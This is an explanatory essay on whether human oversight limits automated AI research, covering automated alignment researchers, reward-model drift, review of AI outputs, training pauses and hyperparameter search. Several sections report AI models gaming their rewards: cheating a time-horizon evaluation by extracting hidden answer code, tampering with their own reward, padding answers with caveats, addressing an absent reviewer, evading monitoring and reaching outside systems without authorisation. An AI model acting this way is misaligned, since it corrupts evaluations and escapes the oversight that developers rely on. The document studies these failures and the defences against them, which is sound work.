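In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how far AI agents could repair another model's faults once people had identified them. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten alignment failures (ways a model's behaviour departs from what people want from it). These were deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), hallucination, concealing uncertainty, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking, complying with disguised harmful requests, and obeying instructions hidden in documents.

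Four agents first surveyed the published research on each failure. Five others then worked on that failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate system scored the trained model on several published benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks it used but never saw the test questions. They could build on one another's results.

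For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero, so agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest one. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

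The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. All ten also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts in which monitoring software and a follow-up review found cheating.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. The conditions favoured the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. The researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its result, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

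In a fairer test of human guidance, agents started from one of the researchers' ideas. These 30 runs did about as well as 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. In another test, giving five agents five different human ideas made their early proposals more varied, but the agents soon converged on similar methods and did no better.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Developers of open models have used hundreds of thousands of human or AI comparisons for alignment training.

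The small dataset is impressive, but the early version had already learned from some alignment data. The score also covered only ten kinds of failure and came from the same audit that guided the search. So the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of alignment training.

### Who chose the failures?

People chose what the agents should fix. Chen and colleagues picked the ten failures because researchers had studied them widely and deployed models might plausibly show them. The team used benchmarks that other researchers had already built. Before using each one, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test brought out the failure. They then matched each failure with a model that had plenty of room to improve.

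Before the agents started, people had therefore already identified the failures and built reliable tests for them, which is the work a blind spot would prevent a model from doing. Fixing a failure is much easier at that point than discovering one that has no name or test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, without benchmarks, agents "have nothing to hill-climb against".

The choice of tests also affected whether a repair worked beyond the benchmark used to develop it. When agents tried to improve a single benchmark for hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and made results worse by 11.9% on another, though it did well on a third. The team repeated the experiment for disguised harmful requests, using three benchmarks separately. Each time, the winning method raised the score on its own benchmark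 but made almost no difference, on average, on the others.

Chen and colleagues also had to anticipate side effects. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission got 48 points on a combined safety measure, but it failed a check because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission to pass every check got 22. The researchers had added the refusal check in advance because they knew that refusing more requests is the easiest way to look safe. Without it, the search would have picked a less useful model.

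The study used an automated auditing tool called Petri to find failures. An auditor model invents scenarios and holds conversations intended to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model scores the worst thing the tested model does. Petri can find situations that nobody has written down, but each audit in this study began with instructions naming the behaviour to look for and a rubric for scoring it, so Petri was finding new examples of known failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the main experiments, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the search and the scoring.

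Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new failures from those of earlier model generations. It could learn by predicting each past generation's failures from what developers knew about the one before. This might work well for failures that grow gradually, but the model would be less likely to predict a failure with no precursor in earlier models.

### Failures that appear only in use

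Some failures may escape any test a developer can write before release. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that is superhuman in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Automated researchers in an isolated data centre could keep raising benchmark scores without getting better at the work the benchmarks represent.

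Reed's premise is that models get good at what they practise. He argues that training a model for most jobs without records of people at work is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code programmers write is the work itself. Learning more from each example would not help with jobs that have no recorded examples.

Reed doubts that simulation could fill the gap, because AI researchers would need to know what success looks like in a field they don't yet understand. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as whether customers will buy a new product. To show that tests can mislead, he cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders had accepted on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

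The Anthropic study may show the same problem on a small scale. For deception, the method in the middle of the benchmark ranking did as well in Petri's audits as the top-ranked method, so higher benchmark scores had stopped leading to better behaviour in conversation. Chen and colleagues offer other explanations, including that such small models had little room left to improve.

The best reply to Reed is that an AI doesn't need to master a job before release if it can learn quickly once it starts. Reed answers that researchers could not tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. But developers could hold back entire games, programming languages and scientific datasets from training, then measure how fast a model learns each one. Success on these tests would not prove that the model could learn to run a company, but it would give isolated researchers something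 meaningful to improve. Faster learning could also replace years of data collection with a much shorter period of learning on the job.

Even if this reply is right, the AI still needs contact with the world. One source is logs of real use, which can contain failures that nobody thought to test for. If an accountant reverses the bookkeeping model's entry, the log records the correction, and another model could find it. But a mistake that nobody notices looks like a success in the log. Customers also have to agree to share their data, and failures that emerge only over several days of work take longer to observe and fix.

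As with expert data, the problem is smaller for AI research than for other work, because a training run shows whether a new method lowered the model's error. Automated research could therefore keep making models better at AI research for some time, even if they remained unreliable at diplomacy or drone design.

### Does the missing information have to come from a person?

Step 4 is too strong. The bookkeeping model needs something that contradicts its mistake, which could be an accountant, an accounting standard or a set of accounts that an auditor had rejected. People produced the standard and the rejected accounts, but nobody has to write a new training example or mark each answer by hand. In other fields, the correction might come from a laboratory instrument or a failed program, with no human judgement involved.

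People are harder to replace when the standard is their own reaction, such as whether they find an explanation clear, although training a reward model takes only a sample of those reactions. People also have blind spots, so if a developer hires ten accountants with the same training, all ten may make the same mistake.

The harder question is whether people are needed to notice a failure that no one has identified before. People did this for the Anthropic study, but Chen and colleagues didn't ask agents to try, so the results don't show whether agents could have done it. Even if people remain better at this, it might not take much labour. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test, which agents could then use to look for a fix. One person who spotted the bookkeeping mistake might then do as much good as a team paid to write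 hundreds of corrected accounts.

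## Can people be taken out of judging training outputs?

One observant person may be enough to notice a blind spot, but judging outputs is a much larger job because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes. A run with 1,000 tasks and 64 attempts at each produces 64,000 outputs. Reading them all would take about 5,300 hours at five minutes each.

Developers stopped using people to score most individual training outputs years ago. People now mostly build the scorers and check that they still reward the right things. Whether AI can take over that work too depends on how each kind of score works and how it fails.

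### How an output gets its score

The oldest method still in use is a reward model trained on people's preferences, such as accountants' choices between two explanations of a spreadsheet error. It gives each answer a number *r*, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer a person would prefer:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using RL with such a reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People still decide which answer is better. They also have to compare new answers as the model changes, because a reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from.

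Later that year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a model for some of the comparisons. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but the model judged harmlessness by choosing which of two answers better followed a list of principles Anthropic had written. With this kind of AI feedback, people write the principles and read enough of the results to see whether the judge applies them as intended, since a principle such as "be honest about uncertainty" leaves a lot open to interpretation.

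A rubric leaves less open to interpretation. For the spreadsheet explanation, it might give four points for identifying the wrong cell, four for saying why the figure is wrong, and two for wording that an office manager would understand. A model decides which criteria the answer meets and adds up the points. Nothing outside the rubric affects the score, so an explanation could earn full marks and still recommend an illegal fix. People choose the criteria and weights, although Meta's Autodata agents drafted rubrics themselves when given a research paper.

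With a verifiable reward, a program scores each attempt, so no person or model has to judge it. Someone still has to write the program, or check one that an agent wrote, and decide whether passing its checks is close enough to doing the job.

Developers of the most capable models combine these methods. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a reward for honesty in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It also describes an automated system that reviews every RL environment before and during training, and people rule on the ones it flags. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists better reward models among the company's changes to RL on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) partly credits "more careful and consistent grading" for the improved behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model the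 company released in September. Neither company says how many people do this work.

### Why a score drifts from what people wanted

Suppose the accountants usually preferred longer explanations because those were more complete. The reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself. This does little harm early in training, when the explanations from the model being trained get longer by including more of what matters. Once they include everything useful, that model can still raise its score by padding them.

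The same thing can happen with any imperfect scorer, because training rewards overrated outputs as well as good ones. As real improvements become harder to find, more of the remaining gains in score come from outputs the scorer overrates.

Gao and colleagues (2022) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, and trained other reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then trained language models to score well with a proxy and used the gold-standard model to check whether the answers had really improved.

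To track how far training had moved a language model from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible outputs:

KL = average of log(probability under trained model / probability under starting model)

The average is over outputs that the trained model produces, and KL is zero when the models are identical. If *d* is the square root of KL, the true reward gained through RL followed

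*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model's size and training data. True reward peaks where the curve's slope is zero, at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). It falls back to its starting value at *d* = e^(*a*/*b*), about 2.7 times as far out.

With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36, at a KL of about 7.4. At a KL of about 55, the model is no better than when training began. If a better reward model lowered *b* by a fifth, to 0.4, the peak gain would rise by about a third, to about 1.8, at a KL of about 20.

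Some obvious remedies didn't help much. When Gao and colleagues penalised the language model for moving away from its starting point, the proxy's score at a given distance rose, but true reward didn't measurably improve. Larger language models performed better overall, but the gap between their proxy and true scores was about as large as for smaller ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of people's. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

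It is harder to say how much further training could go with more human comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clear law for its effect.

Gao and colleagues used a model as the gold standard, so they measured drift from that model's preferences, not from people's. With either standard, a developer who watches only the proxy's score can't tell when true quality has peaked, so they need a check closer to the intended standard. If that standard is what people want, people have to supply at least some of the checks, though they can judge only occasional samples.

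### When a model cheats the check

A program that runs tests doesn't favor longer answers, but a model may pass the tests without doing the task. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

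| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is well beyond the range its tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR had to rely on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

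The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although both use the same set of attempts. Somebody had to decide what counted as doing the task, and that couldn't be determined from the test scores. METR also had to detect the cheating, and any it missed would have counted as success and inflated even the lowest estimate.

In training, a model gets rewarded for cheating that would spoil a measurement in an evaluation. To test the consequences, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own RL environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model attacked systems outside its assigned task, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

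This is good evidence that a faulty check can do damage well beyond the task it scores. But Anthropic chose environments known to be faulty, so the experiment doesn't show how many such environments a normal training run could include without similar damage.

### When human checking fell behind

Anthropic's account of early 2026 shows how a shortage of human judgement can slow development. In February, the company discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to raise its honesty score by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments before continuing.

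By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. Automated monitors could flag a suspicious environment, but a person had to rule on each flag. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put those back only after fixing them.

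The shortage of human judgement was only one reason for the freeze. Anthropic had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking, and it needed to clean up years of old code. Even so, the episode fits the definition of a bottleneck fairly well, because making environments had become faster but part of the checking was still limited by how fast people could work.

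Hiring more reviewers would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing flags and trying to make its monitors more precise. More precise monitors would also reduce the number of flags people have to review, so it seems some of this work could be automated.

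### How much would people have to read?

In its summary of the experiment with automated alignment researchers, Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure. One way to find them is for people to read a random sample of outputs.

The chance of seeing a fault at least once follows the same formula as a model's chance of solving a task at least once. If the fault occurs in a share *f* of outputs, a 95% chance of seeing it requires reading *n* outputs, where

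*n* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *f*) ≈ 3 / *f*

Checking for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 outputs therefore requires reading about 3,000 of them, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 outputs, checking for it requires reading about 30,000, which takes 2,500 hours.

At the $150 an hour that OpenAI paid former bankers for training data, 250 hours would cost $37,500 and 2,500 hours $375,000. Fifty people could finish the 250 hours of work in a day. Large developers can afford this, so sampling for rare faults need not be a strict bottleneck.

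Five minutes is enough to read a short answer, but not the record of an agent that has worked all day. At two hours each, 3,000 records would take 6,000 hours to read. The formula also holds only if readers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, they have to read twice as much. Each new version of a model may also have new faults, so the reading has to be repeated.

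An AI monitor can reduce how much people have to read. Suppose it flags 1% of all outputs, including 80% of those with the one-in-1,000 fault. About 8% of the flagged outputs then contain the fault, so a person has a 95% chance of seeing it after reading only 36 of them, which takes three hours instead of 250.

The saving disappears if the monitor can't detect the fault. Models often make the same errors, so the monitor may flag none of the affected outputs, and a person who reads only flagged outputs will never find them. Developers would still need to read a random sample of outputs, even if their monitors were good at catching known faults.

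### What happens to reviewers when output grows

Software companies have already had to review far more AI-written work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. It analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. After ten months, the company was close to its target and AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

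Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. When people reviewed a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. In a case like this, a policy requiring human approval might look unchanged even as people gave each change much less thought.

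The company did not see more faulty code as a result, at least by the available measures. Developers reversed changes and made later fixes about as often as before. Perhaps automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or some of the human review was never necessary. Some mistakes may also take longer to be noticed.

Other studies suggest that AI-written code can need more attention than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that people often steer the agent instead of checking the code independently.

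AI developers may not be able to cut human review as safely as software companies can. Faulty code can crash or draw complaints, so a company has another chance to find it. A faulty reward may just produce higher scores, and by the time somebody notices, the model may have learned a habit that appears in other tasks. A roughly stable rate of reversed changes at a software company is therefore weak evidence that people can stop checking rewards.

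### Deciding when to stop

People can also oversee training by deciding when it should stop, without judging each output. OpenAI described such a system in August. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

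This system needs few people but a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, about a sixth less of the original work would get done.

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training over safety or security concerns:

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
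|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, following an incident in July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some were still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

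The summer pauses followed incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training. AI helped with the work needed to end the pause, but the company decided when that work was sufficient.

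OpenAI's two pauses in RL training lasted 25 days in total, so RL on its latest models was on hold for nearly a third of the time between the July incident and 1 October. The company probably lost less progress than that, because some smaller-scale work continued, but the delay was still substantial. OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report on the September pause.

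People can only stop a run in time if they learn that something is wrong. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the summer incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

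Anthropic's latest training delay was a precaution, meant to give it time to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects have continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

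Outsiders can do little to check how long the delay was. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pre-training begins. The article accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

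Neither company has stopped releasing models. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to limit their models' capabilities until they can monitor the models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that this was a proposal, not an agreement between companies.

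For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic's policy is not to use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety work can go ahead. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, about 60 to 90 days, for any model significantly more powerful than its predecessors. Better automated judges could make the safety work during that time faster or more thorough, but they would not shorten the wait unless the regulator allowed it.

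## Is hyperparameter search limited by compute or by programming skill?

A developer with good data and a reliable score still has to find good hyperparameters. As AI takes over the coding, the search should be getting much easier if it is mainly a programming problem, but faster coding will help much less if it depends mostly on trial runs.

### What researchers tune

Besides the learning rate and batch size, researchers choose the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, and the momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one. They also choose the size of the model's random starting parameters and how the learning rate changes during the run. Each setting can differ between parts of a model. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, a study from Apple, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) tuned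 settings separately for 13 types of component.

The settings affect one another. Each update moves the parameters in a direction that the training program estimates from one batch of examples. In a batch four times as large, the random error in that estimate is half as large, so the model can take bigger steps. For AdamW, a widely used method of calculating updates, a batch that grows by a factor *κ* calls for

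new learning rate = √*κ* × old learning rate

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate carried over between batch sizes when it was scaled with the square root of the batch size, but not without this adjustment. They derived the same rule for weight decay. Tuning one setting at a time can therefore miss the best combination. For example, a researcher who tunes the learning rate and then quadruples the batch size has to double the learning rate.

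Interactions between hyperparameters can also make a search easier. According to *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026), when researchers adjust learning rate, batch size and momentum together, many combinations perform nearly as well as the best one.

### What a search costs

The simplest method is grid search, which tries every combination. Five settings with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If each trial uses a thousandth of the final run's compute, the grid uses 1.024 times as much compute as the final run. A sixth setting with four values would quadruple the total.

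Random search tries combinations picked at random. The number of trials depends on how good a result the researcher wants, and can be calculated with the same formula used for spotting a rare fault in a sample of outputs. A 95% chance of hitting at least one of the best 5% of combinations takes 59 trials, or about 6% of the final run's compute. Hitting one of the best 1% with the same probability takes 299 trials, or about 30%. Random search also tries a new value of every setting in each trial, while the grid tests only four learning rates in 1,024 runs. With many settings, though, even the best 1% of combinations can include some that are far from the best.

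Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to predict how untested combinations of settings will perform, and picks a promising one to try next. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which this beat random search on a few benchmarks, but also one in which it did no better when there were many settings. The basic method runs trials one after another, which wastes time if a developer has enough chips to run many at once.

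Hyperband saves compute by stopping poor runs early. In one of the paper's examples, it starts 81 random combinations and trains each for one unit of time. It keeps the best third and trains those for three units, then keeps the best third of those, and so on until one combination gets the full 81 units:

81 × 1 + 27 × 3 + 9 × 9 + 3 × 27 + 1 × 81 = 405 units

Training all 81 combinations to the end would take 6,561 units, about 16 times as many.

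Stopping runs early might discard a combination that starts slowly but would have won in the end. Hyperband reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with fewer combinations and longer minimum runs, and in the final repeat it trains all five combinations to the end. The whole example covers 128 combinations in 1,701 units, as much as 21 full trials. On three image-recognition datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, although a Bayesian method that also stopped poor runs early beat it on one of them.

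Here is what each search would cost if a full trial takes a thousandth of the final run's compute:

| Search | Combinations tried | Share of final run's compute |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full grid | 1,024 | 102.4% |
| Random search for one of the best 1% | 299 | 29.9% |
| Random search for one of the best 5% | 59 | 5.9% |
| Hyperband, all rounds | 128 | 2.1% |
| Hyperband, first round only | 81 | 0.5% |

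Early stopping is riskier for language models than these figures suggest. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested 4,842 schedules for lowering the learning rate over a run, for five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. Lowering the rate early reduces the model's error sooner but slows its later progress, so the schedule with the lowest error after a tenth of the training may not have the lowest error at the end.

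All the figures in the table also assume that settings found in a run a thousandth the size of the final one will work at full size. If every trial needed the full-size model, even 59 trials would use as much compute as 59 final runs.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

In a network set up the standard way, the best learning rate changes with the network's width, which is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) notes that researchers then have to retune the rate at each scale. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate for a simple network shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. In the same paper, training broke down when a translation model used settings copied from one a quarter as wide.

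The reason is that each output of a layer adds up contributions from all *n* of its inputs. The random starting parameters push in different directions and partly cancel out, but a training update pushes in directions that reinforce one another. With AdamW and similar methods, one update therefore changes the output by about

*n* × learning rate × typical size of an input

Doubling the width *n* doubles the change, and dividing the learning rate by *n* keeps it constant. But the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, doesn't add up *n* inputs, so the same cut would leave it barely trained. Maximal update parametrisation (µP) gives each kind of layer its own rules, so that they all learn at a similar pace at any width. A researcher can then tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one.

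*Tensor Programs V* applied µP to GPT-3 by tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pre-training, and the larger model performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. Some of that gain may have come from the new model's more precise arithmetic and its different design for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others.

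The translation experiments offer a cleaner comparison, in which the same compute was enough for either 64 trials on the narrow model or five on the full one. The median result was slightly better with the narrow model's settings, at 35.33 against 35.00 on a standard translation score. Bad luck also mattered much less with the narrow model, where the worst quarter of searches ended at 35.27 or below, compared with 33.62 or below for the full model.

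Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended such rules to deeper models, larger batches and longer training. They tuned a model with 50 million parameters and used its settings in a run with more than 400 times the compute. At that scale, the model reached the same error about 1.3 times as fast with separate settings for each component as with the best uniform settings.

Another approach is to train many small models, record which settings work best and fit a formula to them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly one million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, they arrived at

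learning rate = 1.79 × *N*^−0.713 × *D*^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × *D*^0.571

For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. The researchers left this size out when they fitted the formulas, then trained 120 models at that size with different settings. The predicted settings gave an error within 0.1% of the lowest they found.

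### Why compute looks like the limit

Programming was never the hard part of hyperparameter search. The published Hyperband algorithm, for example, is eleven lines long. AutoML, software that automates machine-learning work, began with hyperparameter search (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Whither AutoML?*), before language models could write useful code.

Better search code would also save little time. In Hyperband's image experiments, training took nearly all the time, and overheads such as setting up and checking the models added less than 5%. By Amdahl's law, eliminating these overheads would make the search at most about 1.05 times as fast.

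Each trial takes far more compute with a language model, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, calls traditional hyperparameter search infeasible for that reason. Fitted formulas avoid repeating the search, but fitting them requires an initial one. The search behind *Predictable Scale* would have occupied 1,000 chips for about six weeks.

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much compute it can take to tune a single setting. The researchers tried up to seven learning rates on models of four sizes, training each model on about 120 billion tokens. If they ran every combination, the search took about 90% as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter model they trained afterwards, by a rough estimate that multiplies parameters by tokens. The resulting formula may work for many later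 models, but a developer that changes its training method enough may have to run another search.

### How skill reduces the number of runs

This argument assumes a fixed number of runs. Suppose a researcher can rule out nine-tenths of the combinations without losing any of the best 1%. The best ones then make up 10% of what remains, so 29 random trials have the same 95% chance of finding one as 299 did before. Xin and colleagues interviewed 16 AutoML users and found that people's intuition and knowledge of their field often made up for gaps in the tools. Those interviews ended in early 2020, so they offer little evidence of what current AI could contribute.

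Choosing a search method that suits the problem also saves runs. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned components separately, they found "cliffs", or learning rates beyond which training failed. These differed between components by factors of a hundred or more. Random search did badly unless the researchers set its range carefully, because otherwise either every run failed or the range excluded the best values. Standard Bayesian optimisation often failed too. But there were few false optima away from the cliffs, so the researchers got good results by searching close to the best combination found so far.

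Theory can sometimes replace much of the search. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) traced most of µP's advantage with AdamW to the embedding layer, which learns too slowly in the standard setup. Raising its learning rate in proportion to the model's width made training much smoother and improved transfer. If this holds for the largest models, a developer could get most of the benefit of µP by changing one setting.

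Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *GQA-μP* that µP can be hard to derive for a new architecture. They worked out the rules for grouped-query attention, a design that saves memory by sharing some of the attention mechanism's calculations. Once someone has derived the rules for a design, every developer using it can tune a small model instead of a large one.

Programming skill matters too, mostly outside the search loop. If an engineer makes the training code twice as fast, the same chips can run twice as many trials. A careful engineer also wastes fewer trials. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a mistake in one of the scaling rules they built on, and it was enough to make their checks fail. *Tensor Programs V* recommends training models of several widths for just a few steps and measuring whether any layer's values grow or shrink with width. This takes almost no compute and can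 reveal a faulty implementation before a long search begins.

The GPT-3 experiment shows how a programming error can turn into a compute problem. The researchers retrained the original model as a comparison but accidentally gave it the wrong attention design, and they noticed only after all the experiments were done. They also lacked the resources to rerun it with more precise arithmetic, so it is unclear exactly how much of the improvement came from tuning.

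### When can intelligence replace a test?

Cunningham's draft essay on innovation, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, offers a way to reconcile the two arguments. He pictures every possible design as a point on a landscape, where the height of the point is how well the design performs. Clouds hide the height until someone tests that point.

On a random landscape, testing one point gives no information about any other. Even the best researcher can only avoid repeating tests, so progress depends entirely on how many tests they can run. On a rugged landscape, nearby points have similar heights but distant ones are unrelated. A simple rule based on the closest results is enough, and extra intelligence still adds little. On a landscape with deeper structure, results in one place help predict heights far away, so a better theory of that structure can replace tests.

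Error seems to vary with learning rate and batch size in a structured way. *Predictable Scale* found a single valley with a fairly flat floor, and its formulas predicted the best settings for a model from the results of smaller runs. This structure makes skill valuable, but it also limits how much more anyone could gain. In the test with a billion parameters, perfect tuning of those two settings would have reduced the error by less than 0.1% compared with using the formulas. Cunningham's draft similarly says that people have probably already come close to the best design where the landscape is smooth.

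Performance seems to vary less smoothly with the settings for individual components, at least near values where a small change makes it drop sharply. With a completely new training method, researchers need some runs just to learn whether the old tuning rules still apply.

### When small runs mislead

Two of the fitted formulas disagree about whether the learning rate should rise or fall with more data. With ten times as much data, the one in *Predictable Scale* doubles the learning rate, while the one from Zhou and colleagues cuts it by more than half. This is probably partly because Zhou and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, while *Predictable Scale* let it grow with the amount of data. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* confirms that some rules for enlarging the batch make the best learning rate rise with more data. But the square-root rule for batch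 size accounts for a bit less than half of the gap between the two formulas. The studies also used different learning-rate schedules and architectures, so a developer can't safely copy either formula without knowing the conditions behind it.

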